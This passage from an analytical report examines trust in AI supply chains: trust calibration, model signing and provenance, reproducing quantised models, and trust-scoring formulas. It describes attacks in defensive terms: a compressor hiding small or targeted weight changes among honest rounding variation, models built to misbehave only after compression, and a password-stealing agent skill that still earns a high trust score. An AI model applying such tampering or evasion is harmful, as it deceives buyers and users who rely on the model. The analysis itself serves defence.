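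Researchers do not appear to have used these scales on AI suppliers yet. Balayn and colleagues relied on interviews and believed their study was the first to examine trust between people and organisations throughout an AI supply chain. They left open whether findings from other industries would apply. A survey of firms that buy from AI suppliers would be a sensible next step. The existing statements would need few changes to suit the insurer's dealings with the software firm, but they would not suit its exposure to the laboratory, because the insurer has never negotiated with the laboratory and can't say whether it was fair.

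### Comparing a user's trust with the machine's trustworthiness

A questionnaire records an attitude at one moment, but a user's trust can change during a single conversation. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that continually estimates how much its user trusts it and compares this with an estimate of how trustworthy it is. Fifteen people took part in one session each, five on hiring tasks, five on financial and five on legal. The system logged 144 steps across the sessions.

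At each step, the participant accepted or rejected the chatbot's answer. The participant also rated, from 1 to 7, their self-confidence, the answer's reliability and predictability, and the importance of the task. The system turned the decision and ratings into a human trust estimate, H, between 0 and 1, using subjective logic, a method of reasoning with uncertain evidence. The decision had a weight of 0.845 and the ratings had the remaining 0.155, so H mainly measures reliance.

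M, the estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, began at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general benchmark. A hidden experimenter then introduced faults into some answers and prompted the model to correct or explain others. After each of these events, the experimenter recorded whether it counted for or against the chatbot and how strongly, and the system recalculated M.

The trust gap is H − M. If the gap is above a set threshold, the system classes the user as trusting too much, and if it is below the negative of that threshold, as trusting too little. In between, it treats trust as calibrated. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring. Part of one session, in which a participant without legal training worked on a legal task, went like this:

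| Step | Event | H | M | H − M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session opens | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | The experimenter introduces a fault | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | The participant's estimated trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | The experimenter introduces a second fault | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | The system registers the participant's reaction | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |

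The large gap at step 5 is partly due to timing. The system lowered M before the participant saw the faulty answer, but could lower H only after the participant rated it.

The starting value caused a larger problem. All fifteen sessions opened with a verdict of too little trust because the participants' initial values of H ran from 0.540 to 0.746, below 0.925. Yet the participants had reported a fairly positive attitude, averaging about 5 out of 7. A general benchmark score is also a poor measure of how well a model sorts legal evidence. Some of the scoring was wrong because the opening questionnaire didn't reverse its items on privacy concern and risk aversion, so more worried participants began with higher trust scores.

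H did not change after 16 of the 25 recorded faults. The participants may have missed those faults, or noticed them and thought them unimportant. Some said they tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended tasks, but not errors in tasks with a clear right answer. H doesn't show whether a user was tolerant or inattentive, and the difference matters a lot for safety.

A smaller gap doesn't show that a user's judgement has improved. When the system classed participants as trusting too much, prompts that corrected an answer narrowed the gap in all six cases. But a correction counts as favourable evidence about the machine, so it raises M by design. In three of those cases, H, the user's estimated trust, also rose.

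Ding and colleagues accept that a study this small supports claims about the system and hardly any about users. It shows that a chatbot can maintain both estimates during a conversation, and running it exposed faults that the researchers hadn't seen in the design. It can't show which interventions help people, because the experimenter chose when to intervene, often just after trust had fallen, and the participants could see the trust scores throughout. No one has established that 0.8 for a person means the same as 0.8 for a machine. If it doesn't, subtracting one score from the other doesn't give a meaningful result.

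The insurer would have particular trouble with M. In the experiment, someone who already knew about the faults assigned the evidence by hand, but with a real assistant, most of the work is finding the faults.

### Why adoption, downloads and spending mislead

Companies and model hubs already count adoption, downloads and spending, but these figures are closer to measures of reliance than of trust. Balayn and colleagues point out that research on trust in AI has also used measures of reliance to measure trust. In their study, two thirds of the customer organisations expressed distrust of language models that a count of users would miss, since the participants all worked on such models or used them regularly.

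Management research has taken a similar shortcut. Zaheer and Harris describe a 1998 study that treated repeated alliances between the same firms as a sign of trust, without testing that assumption directly. Some research suggests that a history of dealings builds trust, but Zaheer and Harris also list a 1994 study in which the amount of past interaction had no such effect. Firms may renew a contract because they are satisfied, or because changing suppliers would cost too much.

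Downloads are worse evidence than renewals because downloading a model doesn't commit anyone to using it. A security researcher may download a model because she suspects it is malicious. An automated program that downloads a copy every night adds 365 downloads a year, even though someone decided only once to use the model.

Spending depends on prices, the buyer's size and the number of alternatives. It can also rise with distrust. If the insurer doubts the assistant, it may pay the software firm for extra filters and monitoring, and spend more than a rival that trusts the assistant and buys the basic version.

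Behaviour is more informative when people have a real choice and the researcher knows what is at stake. The insurer could let its clerks decide which of the assistant's answers to check before sending them, with enough time to check them all and no penalty for doing so. If they checked 60% of answers about exclusions and 5% of answers about office hours, the difference would reflect how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely the clerks think one is. If two assistants answered the same questions, the stakes would be the same for both, and a clerk who checked one assistant's answers much less often would probably trust it more.

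Popularity is also weak evidence that a product deserves trust, because buyers copy each other. Five product managers in the interviews felt reassured that another organisation trusted the same service or its supplier, or used any language model at all. If a hundred firms adopt a model because another firm did, and that firm relied on the supplier's reputation, it is possible that none of them tested the model. An insurer that wants to learn from other customers should therefore ask which of them tested the model, and on what questions.

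## What can be checked about a model's origins?

Another customer's test results help the insurer only if both companies use the same model, and a shared name doesn't establish that they do. Cryptographic methods can establish it. They can also show who published a file and, with more effort, how it was made. They can't show whether the assistant answers well, so they don't replace testing.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

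A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to resist deliberate forgery. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a different one. *Sentry* explains that it is also impractical to find two files with the same hash, or to construct a file with a chosen hash. If the tuning firm hashes its downloaded copy of the base model and gets the hash the laboratory published, it almost certainly has the laboratory's file. But the firm has to trust the place where it read the hash, because an attacker who replaced the model on the hub could also replace a hash printed on the same page.

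A digital signature on a model file shows that someone with a particular private key approved that exact file. The signer has two linked keys, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. She uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. The signature doesn't show whose key it is or whether a thief has copied it.

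A certificate authority can vouch that a key belongs to a particular person or organisation, but authorities make mistakes and suffer attacks. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, which issued certificates for websites. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the response, a system of public logs listing the certificates that authorities issue. The operator of such a transparency log can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without being detected. The log doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but the website's owner may find it by checking the log.

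Log operators arrange the entries in a Merkle tree. They hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs until a single hash covers the whole log. To prove that an entry is present, the operator supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, which is about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

### Signing and checking one model

Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted it to models. Suppose the laboratory wants to sign its base model, a folder of several large files.

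1. The signing program hashes every file and writes the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
2. An employee logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming that she controls the account.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the key to the account, typically for about ten minutes.
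4. The program signs the manifest and submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor returns a proof that the log includes them.
5. The laboratory publishes the signature, certificate and proof beside the model. It has no further use for the private key, so it doesn't have to guard the key for years.

The model signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives this evidence a common format. The signature covers the whole manifest, so nobody can replace one of the listed files unnoticed. The signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. They can also sign with their own long-term keys instead of Sigstore's temporary ones.

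To check the model, the tuning firm hashes its own copy and compares the results with the manifest. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the proof from the log. It must also specify whose signature it expects, because an impostor's signature would be valid for the impostor's own account. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires both an account and an identity provider. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite attackers on Hugging Face who made their models appear to come from reputable organisations.

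Meiklejohn and colleagues also measured how long signing and checking take. On a powerful server, hashing and signing the 30-gigabyte Llama-3.1-8B took about 1.5 seconds. The largest model they tried, the 2,276-gigabyte Llama-3.1-405B, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it for hashing. Checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time. A buyer can avoid most of the wait by hashing the model as it arrives, so time is seldom a good reason to skip the check. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while a separate pass afterward added up to 53%.

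A signature shows only that someone in control of an account approved the model file. This falls a little short of the aim described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), which is to confirm that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". In 2023 a researcher found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which an attacker could have used to upload models in other people's names. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could act as the identity provider, but then a thief who took over a laboratory's hub account might also be able to sign as the laboratory. The laboratory could discover the false signature only if it monitored the Rekor log.

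The file can also change after the check. Kliukovkin notes that another program with access to the same storage could alter the weights before the model server loads them. Even an honest laboratory can put a valid signature on a bad model.

### Records of how someone made the model

The tuning firm can sign an attestation of how it made the fine-tuned weights, since a signature on the weights alone doesn't show the insurer this. The usual format comes from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps in a supply chain. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains that an in-toto statement has one or more subjects, a type of claim and the claim itself. The tuning firm's subject would be the hash of its fine-tuned weights. Its claim might be that a named training program made the weights from a base model with hash A and conversations with hash B. If the laboratory has signed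 A and the annotation company has signed B, the insurer can follow the hashes from one supplier to the next.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets standards for such records. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the builder, the instructions, the settings and the hashes of everything that went into the build. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the scheme's original four levels, which ranged from a basic record at Level 1 to review by two people and a hermetic build, which can use only inputs declared in advance, at Level 4. Later versions divide the levels differently. A higher level makes the record harder to fake, but a firm could reach the top level while training on poor data. SLSA also doesn't cover how an artifact gets from the builder to the buyer.

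Kainan and Hershman stress that a valid signature doesn't show that a statement is true or complete. If the tuning firm also trained on a dataset it wanted to hide, it could omit that dataset and sign the rest, so the insurer still has to trust whoever wrote the record.

An AI bill of materials helps a buyer check whether a known problem affects a product. If a dataset turns out to contain illegal images, as LAION-5B did, the buyer can search the list for that dataset. The bill of materials in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) includes the model's hash, training data, software libraries, hardware, and settings such as the level of compression.

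The list may be incomplete, even if its author is honest. Radanliev and colleagues cite research in which tools for making ordinary software bills of materials often produced different lists for the same software, which means at least one list was wrong in each case. Radanliev and colleagues report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" for their own system, but they tested it in a simulated research environment, mainly on a model that predicts cancer outcomes. We can infer little from this result about a language model from several suppliers.

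### TAIBOM and AIBoMGen

Two research systems try to make a bill of materials harder to falsify. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) signs each part of an AI system and records how the parts relate. The entry for a training dataset contains its hash, location, licence and time of last access. TAIBOM also links a model's weights to the training data, code and configuration that produced them. If a library used in training turns out to have a security flaw, users can trace the links to every affected model.

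Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM with model cards and with the two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX. They considered four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering, and tracing the effects of a software flaw. They found TAIBOM better on all four. However, they chose the tasks themselves and compared features, not performance, so they report no detection rates or running times. TAIBOM's ability to detect poisoning is also limited, because a hash can reveal that someone changed a dataset after its owner signed it, but not that it was already poisoned.

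They acknowledge that their system assumes dataset providers and signing authorities are trustworthy, and that "trusted" doesn't mean secure. They have not yet worked out how to withdraw attestations when a component is later found to be compromised. Signing petabytes of data is also difficult. They suggest hashing only a sample of the blocks, but changes to the other blocks would then go undetected.

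*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that records a model's origins instead of leaving that to the model maker. An engineer submits a dataset, a model and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the bill of materials. Engineers can't run their own code on the platform, since that code might falsify the record.

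In tests on a single computer, producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform detects unauthorised changes to all the artifacts it records. Their analysis of other threats found that a poisoned dataset in the correct format would pass, and that an attacker who stole the platform's signing key or broke out of the isolated environment could forge records.

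The larger drawback is that the platform limits what engineers can do. The prototype handles only approved TensorFlow workflows that classify items or predict numbers from tables or images, so the tuning firm couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model. Buyers also have to trust the platform's operator instead of the engineer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, which would at least give the operator no obvious reason to favor a supplier.

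### Evidence from hardware

The tuning firm might instead prove what it did on its own machines. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement of which program ran there and on which inputs. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe three systems that use this kind of hardware. Atlas uses Intel's TDX technology to log a model's training and later use. Laminator produces signed statements about properties of a model and its training. AICert uses a security chip that records which software a machine started with. It links the training settings, the dataset's hash and the final weights, but supports only fine-tuning in a prepared environment.

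These systems need special hardware, and researchers have repeatedly extracted protected information from it through side channels, such as small differences in timing. These faults are real, though Vandendriessche and colleagues have some reason to emphasise them because they built a rival system that avoids such hardware. Even if the hardware were perfect, the insurer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the training program. It would also know only that the program used a dataset with hash B, not whether the conversations in that dataset gave good advice.

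Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its data. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, no such system has yet handled the training of large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times. They propose a more modest scheme in which the laboratory publishes a short code that commits it to a list of training data without revealing the list. The laboratory could later prove that a given document was or wasn't on the list, which might settle a writer's copyright complaint. The code alone wouldn't prove that the laboratory trained on the listed data and nothing else.

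### The signed file and the file that runs

If the software firm quantises the model, the compressed file has a different hash, so the tuning firm's signature no longer applies to it. The software firm can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest compressor can also put a valid signature on an altered model. The buyer needs to know that the compressed file came from the signed one. The best evidence would be for someone else to repeat the compression and get an identical file.

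In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two had no suitable file. None of the other 198 recorded the full environment in which the publisher had compressed the model, including the compiler and processor type. Only 19 stated which release of the compression software the publisher had used. The original weights and other source data were obtainable for up to 148.

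The computing environment can affect the resulting file because the software searches for the best scale for each small block of weights. Some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. This tiny rounding difference can change which scale the software picks, and therefore the numbers it stores. Two honest people can start with the same weights and produce different files, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

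Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only what the model cards disclosed. When they added the rounding setting and the precision that the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on one type of processor. Turning off the combined arithmetic step made the outputs match across the machines in their main comparison, with no measurable loss of quality. The 0 out of 198 therefore reflects missing records, and most of the gap looks easy to close for new models.

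Until then, a compressor could hide changes among the normal variation. In one model, Liu and Tsai estimated that someone could make small random changes to almost 0.2% of the weights without exceeding the limit they had set for honest differences. A targeted attack was harder to catch. When they altered the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", none of their three statistical tests detected the change. The same method failed on a simple sum, so it can't reliably make a model give any chosen answer, but an attacker wouldn't need to control every answer.

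Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever compresses a model sign a list of all the inputs and settings, and that independent parties repeat the work and publish their results. However, other researchers have prepared models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after compression, and repeating an honest compression of such a model would reproduce the attack. Liu and Tsai's trial also involved only one publisher's files and one compression program, so other methods may be easier or harder to reproduce.

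### How much of this evidence exists

Few models have signatures that can be used to check their origins. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the hub's older signing method. The studies predate the first full release of Sigstore's tool for signing models, so the share may have changed. NVIDIA now signs the models in its own catalogue, but Kliukovkin reports that buyers still have to set up the checks manually when they load a model. The signatures don't protect buyers who skip this step. The main public repository for Python software dropped an older kind of signature after few publishers used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

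Documentation is more common but weaker, because a publisher can write anything in a model card. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of general-purpose models on how much they disclose about a model and its components, but Meiklejohn and colleagues note that it relies on self-reporting. A high score therefore indicates openness, but outsiders may still be unable to confirm what the developer disclosed. Bills of materials face a more basic obstacle. In a survey that Vandendriessche and colleagues cite, only about half of the respondents were familiar with them even for ordinary software.

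### Does verification replace trust?

Supporters of verification hope that buyers will no longer have to take a supplier's word. Liu and Tsai point to Debian, a Linux operating system, where volunteers can now rebuild more than 96% of the packages and get identical files. A buyer who can reproduce a file this way doesn't need to know whether the publisher's build machine was secure. Verification is also fairer to unknown suppliers, because a small tuning firm can offer the same proof as a famous one.

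Verification moves trust to other parties. A signature depends on an identity provider and a certificate authority, a hardware attestation depends on a chip maker, and a published rebuild depends on the auditor who ran it. Sigstore also lets users leave the check to the model hub, in which case they are trusting the hub again.

The reply is right, but moving trust can still be a large improvement. A buyer can reasonably find Rekor's operator easier to trust than the tuning firm, because the operator has to keep a list in public, where others can catch a mistake, while the firm makes hundreds of decisions in private and profits if customers think well of them. The danger is that thousands of buyers may depend on the same signing service or the same chip, so one failure could affect them all. Verification also works only for claims that a hash or a repeated computation can settle, so it can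 replace nearly all trust in the hub to copy a file correctly, but very little trust in the annotators to understand insurance.

### Counting unverified parties

One way to measure progress is to count the unverified parties that a buyer still has to trust. A party is unverified for a given claim if it could make the claim false without any check revealing this. The count depends on who is in the supply chain and what anyone checks, and it doesn't require an estimate of how honest each party is.

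One claim to check is that the model inside the insurer's assistant has the history its suppliers describe. The table adds evidence about this claim one piece at a time.

| Evidence | Unverified parties | Count |
|---|---|---|
| None | Laboratory, hub, annotation company, tuning firm, software firm | 5 |
| The laboratory signs the base model through Sigstore, and the tuning firm checks it | Laboratory, identity provider, Sigstore, annotation company, tuning firm, software firm | 6 |
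| The laboratory also monitors the log | Laboratory, Sigstore, annotation company, tuning firm, software firm | 5 |
| The annotation company does the same for its conversations, and an independent platform runs the fine-tuning | Laboratory, Sigstore, annotation company, platform operator, software firm | 5 |
| The insurer repeats the compression and runs the resulting file itself | Laboratory, Sigstore, annotation company, platform operator | 4 |

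Signing at first raises the count because it removes the hub but adds an identity provider and Sigstore. Once the laboratory monitors the log, it can spot a signature made with a false identity token, so the identity provider no longer counts. Sigstore remains because it runs both the certificate authority and the log, so it could in principle issue a false certificate and hide the entry. The independent platform replaces the tuning firm, which leaves the count unchanged. This assumes that someone extends a system like AIBoMGen to language models and that the insurer compares the recorded hashes with the suppliers' signatures. The last step removes the software firm without adding anyone, because the insurer does the work itself. If the software firm hosted the assistant, the insurer couldn't see which file was running, and the count would stay at five.

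Anyone who relies on a model always has to trust the laboratory and the annotation company, because no one else can confirm which data the laboratory trained on or whether people wrote the sample conversations.

The names of the parties in a chain are more useful than the number of parties, because a chain with six well-known parties may be safer than one with four obscure ones. The count also ignores outside attackers. A single company that collected the data, trained the model and sold the assistant would count as one, even if it let nobody check anything. The insurer can partly correct for this by counting each unverified activity separately, so that the company's data collection, training and compression count as three.

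The count is also a minimum, because the insurer would not list a subcontractor if the annotation company passed work to it without telling anyone.

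## How can evidence become a trust score?

A trust score turns the evidence about one supplier or component into a number or grade. Unlike a count of unverified parties, it can distinguish an annotation company with a spotless record from a software firm that leaked customers' chats last year. Its designer can add up marks on a checklist, count successes and failures, or track how repeated dealings turn out. Buyers can't use scores from these different methods in the same way, even when they all run from 0 to 1.

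### Weighted checklists

Scorecard is a free program that examines an open-source project's code repository and scores its security practices. OpenSSF launched it in November 2020 to help users decide how far to trust a project, according to the foundation's *Build better security habits, one test at a time*. Scorecard runs 18 checks, including whether a second person reviews each code change, whether the project signs its releases, and whether it has known, unfixed vulnerabilities.

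Each check gives a mark from 0 to 10. The total is an average weighted by each check's risk level, with weights of 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. If a project scored 10 for code review (high risk) and 0 for declaring a licence (low risk), its average on those two checks would be 7.5.

The software firm could run Scorecard on the open-source packages inside the assistant, but it would learn little about the model's weights, because the checks concern how people write and release code. Scorecard is also limited to what outsiders can see. OpenSSF strongly recommends that developers protect their accounts with a second login step, but GitHub and GitLab keep this information private, so Scorecard has no check for it and does not count it toward the total.

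SkillFortify, the tool in Bhardwaj's paper on agent skills, has a shorter checklist. It scores each skill on four signals between 0 and 1:

| Signal | Weight | A score of 0 | A score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 0.3 | Unsigned, from an anonymous author | Signed by a verified organisation, with a reproducible build |
| Behaviour | 0.3 | Automated analysis of the code finds a critical violation | The analysis finds nothing wrong |
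| Community | 0.2 | New, with no users | Mature and widely used, with no reported issues |
| History | 0.2 | Past vulnerabilities or security incidents | A clean record |

A skill's trust score is the weighted sum T = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H, before any reduction for the other skills it depends on. Bhardwaj gives the first two signals more weight because the author and the tool control them most directly, while the other two build up over time. This is a reason of convenience and doesn't show that a signature is 1.5 times as informative as a clean record.

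SkillFortify then converts the score into a level. A score below 0.25 is L0 (unsigned), from 0.25 to below 0.5 is L1 (signed), from 0.5 to below 0.75 is L2 (community verified), and 0.75 or higher is L3 (formally verified).

The score also decays if nobody updates the skill. After t days, it is the original score multiplied by e^(−0.01t), which halves it in about 69 days. A skill that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.35 after 90 days and 0.14 after 180. A skill with a perfect score would drop out of the top level after 29 days. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a half-life of about 139 days would better match how quickly neglected open-source packages have become risky, and users can change the decay rate.

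When the author publishes an update, SkillFortify reassesses the four signals and the decay starts again, so an author could keep a high score by publishing a trivial change every week. Decay also suits code better than models. Neglected code can contain flaws that attackers have since discovered, but a model's weights don't change until someone replaces them. The insurer would want an unexplained update to lower its trust in the assistant, but SkillFortify's decay rule rewards updating.

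### When good marks hide a fatal fault

Suppose a popular skill for managing calendars comes from a verified publisher and has never caused an incident. Its latest version copies the user's saved passwords to a stranger's server. SkillFortify's analysis detects this and gives the skill 0 for behaviour, but it still gets full marks on the other three signals. Its score is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7, which puts it in the second-highest level. Bhardwaj describes skills at that level as having passed basic behavioural analysis, which this one failed.

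The case is quite realistic. A thief who takes over a publisher's account also gains its signature, its users and its good record. The formula gives these results for the calendar skill and three others:

| Skill | P | B | C | H | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, new, from a verified publisher | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | L3 |
| Popular, but steals passwords | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | L2 |
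| Harmless, new and anonymous | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | L2 |
| Malicious, new and anonymous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | L0 |

The skill that steals passwords ranks above a harmless skill by an unknown author. The harmless skill is "community verified" although it has no users, because the level depends only on the total, not on which signals produced it.

Changing the weights would not solve the problem. If the weight for behaviour is w, a skill that fails on behaviour can still score 1 − w. To put the password-stealing skill in the lowest level, w would have to exceed 0.75, which leaves less than a quarter of the score for everything else.

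Bhardwaj tested how much the weights matter by scoring ten skills with 100 random sets of weights. On average, the standard deviation of a skill's score was 13% of its mean. The paper gives a range of 7% to 17% across the skills, which conflicts with the figure of at least 25% it reports for skills with mixed signals. For the password thief, the expected figure is 26%. Random weights of the same kind would put it in the top level about 58% of the time and in the bottom level less than 2% of the time.

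SkillFortify's scan report does list the violation separately, so a user who reads it would be warned. Its installer can also enforce both a minimum trust level and limits on what a skill may do. But a company that admits any skill at L2 or above and checks nothing else could admit this one despite the violation.

### Vetoes

The simplest remedy is a veto that sets the whole score to 0 whenever the behaviour signal is 0. Bhardwaj proves that favourable evidence never lowers a weighted-sum score, and this would still hold with the veto. An author could not raise the score of password-stealing code by signing it, but removing the theft would restore the score.

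A veto has to apply to the total score. In *Benchmarking Trust*, Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues propose a score for models and datasets that they intended to include such a veto. A rater chooses up to three risks for each of five aspects: fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. The rater marks each risk from 0 to 10 for how unlikely it is, how little harm it would do and how easily someone would detect it. The score for a risk is the cube root of the three marks multiplied together, and the total is a weighted average of the five aspects.

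Rutinowski and colleagues write that a single critical 0 means nobody should trust the model or dataset as a whole. In their printed algorithm, however, a critical 0 sets only that aspect's score to 0. With equal weights, a model with a critical 0 in one aspect and perfect scores in the other four would score 8 out of 10.

Ten machine learning researchers tried the method on three models and three datasets. One dataset was DukeMTMC, which is no longer an accepted resource because it showed people on a university campus who didn't know they were being recorded. Its average score was 3.12, but the lowest fifth of its ratings went down to 0 and two raters gave it a 5. Under the printed algorithm, a total of 0 would require a 0 on every aspect, so the raters' software may have applied the full veto. Either way, raters who knew about the same fault disagreed on whether it should disqualify the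 dataset.

Designers can also use a geometric mean, which lowers the score more for low signals than an ordinary average does. It multiplies the signals together, so a single 0 makes the score 0, but a signal slightly above 0 has a weaker effect. With SkillFortify's weights, a skill with 0.1 for behaviour and 1 for every other signal would score 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5, which is still L2. Using the lowest signal as the score would be stricter, but every new skill would score 0 because it has no users yet.

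A veto depends on the accuracy of its check. On a test set that Bhardwaj built, SkillFortify missed 20 of 270 malicious skills, and a veto would not have stopped those. It raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but Bhardwaj had generated them to contain nothing suspicious, and real skills often do things that look risky. Even for harmless skills like those in the test set, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.4% within the statistical margin of error, which would block 140 of every 10,000. The veto should therefore come with an appeal or a second check.

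A buyer's vetoes depend on what it can't tolerate. The insurer might veto an assistant that reveals one customer's claims to another, but it has no reason to veto a tuning firm for being new.

### Counting successes and failures

If the insurer has tested the assistant, it can start from the test results instead of choosing a weight for each kind of evidence. Subjective logic, the method that Ding and colleagues used in their chatbot, expresses the results as an opinion about a claim. The opinion has a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. It also has a base rate a, the claim's probability before anyone collects specific evidence.

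Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give the usual formulas. If r tests support the claim and s tests count against it, then:

- b = r/(r + s + W)
- d = s/(r + s + W)
- u = W/(r + s + W)

W is the weight of the starting assumption, commonly 2 for a claim with two possible outcomes. A larger W makes uncertainty fall more slowly as tests accumulate. The expected value, b + a·u, counts a fraction of the uncertainty u as success, and that fraction is the base rate a.

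Suppose the claim is that the assistant will state a policy's exclusions correctly. With W = 2 and a = 0.5, the insurer's opinion would depend on its tests as follows:

| Tests | b | d | u | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 passes in 10 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 80 passes in 100 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

The pass rate is 80% in both sets of tests, but the larger set leaves much less uncertainty. Its expected value is also closer to 0.8, because the starting assumption of 0.5 matters less.

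Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each pass rate is. Its parameters are r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. In this example, the curve has a standard deviation of 0.12 after 10 tests and 0.04 after 100. With W = 2 and a = 0.5, the expected value is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This is the pass rate after adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the results.

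The base rate can change which product looks better. If the insurer knows that similar assistants usually state 90% of exclusions correctly, it might set a to 0.9. The expected value is then 0.82 after 8 passes in 10 tests and 0.80 after 80 in 100, so the less-tested assistant scores higher. This is reasonable if the 90% comes from comparable products, but if it comes from a sales brochure, the insurer is rewarding a product for having few tests. An insurer that wants to avoid unpleasant surprises should look at u as well as the expected value.

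The formulas calculate uncertainty only from the number of tests. Someone could ask the same question about burst pipes in 100 different wordings and get an uncertainty of 0.02 without learning anything about travel policies. Herd and Heinemann had a similar problem with software that detects traffic cones for a driver-assistance system. The software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They increased the uncertainty by hand because they might not know enough about the quality of the test data.

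Counts can also hide a fatal fault. If the assistant protects customers' medical records in 999 tests and leaks them in one, the expected value is still 0.998. The insurer would need a separate opinion about leaks, with either a very high minimum score or a veto.

Old successes can also hide a new fault. If the assistant passes 80 tests in 100 and then, after an update, fails ten in a row, the expected value falls only from 0.79 to 0.72. Herd and Heinemann designed a rule for this situation. Their system checks the cone detector in groups of ten video frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Confidence rises gradually with each group that has no violations, but any violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. In their simulations, belief dropped after violations and recovered slowly.

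This works like a soft veto, and it suits a product in service better than a simple count. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the result no longer follows from the counts by ordinary probability theory, but they preferred a prompt alarm to an exact estimate.

Counting works best when each piece of evidence is a pass or a failure of the same kind. A valid signature, a good reference and a correct answer are different kinds of evidence. If the insurer wants to combine all three in one opinion, someone has to decide how many correct answers a signature is worth, which is again the problem of choosing weights.

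### Scores from repeated dealings

A customer also learns about a provider by using its product month after month. Cirne and Calambur (2024), in *Fostering Trust and Quantifying Value of AI and ML*, describe this as a trust game, in which one player hands over something of value and the other decides how much to give back. They call the provider the trustor and the customer the trustee, because the provider invests first and hopes for a return. Usually, the customer is called the trustor.

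The first round of their main example goes like this:

1. The provider has a service worth 1,000,000 points and delivers 65% of its value, or 650,000 points.
2. The service makes the customer more efficient. A multiplier, K, represents this benefit. Here K is 2, so the customer gains 1,300,000 points.
3. The customer gives back 14% of the gain, or 182,000 points, in payments, feedback and labelled data. It keeps 1,118,000.
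4. The provider adds the 182,000 points to the 350,000 it didn't deliver, which makes 532,000.

The same steps can then repeat. If K is above 1, the customer is doing better than it did without the service, which Cirne and Calambur treat as a strong indicator that its trust has reached the minimum for doing business. If K is between 0 and 1, the service makes the customer less efficient, which they consider acceptable only while the product is under development. If K is negative, both sides lose.

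The mathematics must be corrected before anyone could use it to set that minimum. Cirne and Calambur define the threshold as a number between 0 and 1 but compare it with the value delivered, which is 650,000 points in the example, so any ordinary delivery would pass. Their formula for several rounds also multiplies totals that it should combine round by round. If the first round repeated four times, the formula would credit the provider with 64 times the first repayment instead of four times.

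A bigger difficulty is that K measures how useful the service seems to the customer. The insurer might renew the contract for years because it finds that the assistant doubles its staff's efficiency, even if the assistant wrongly tells some policyholders that they have no cover. Those policyholders aren't players in the game, so their losses affect K only if they complain.

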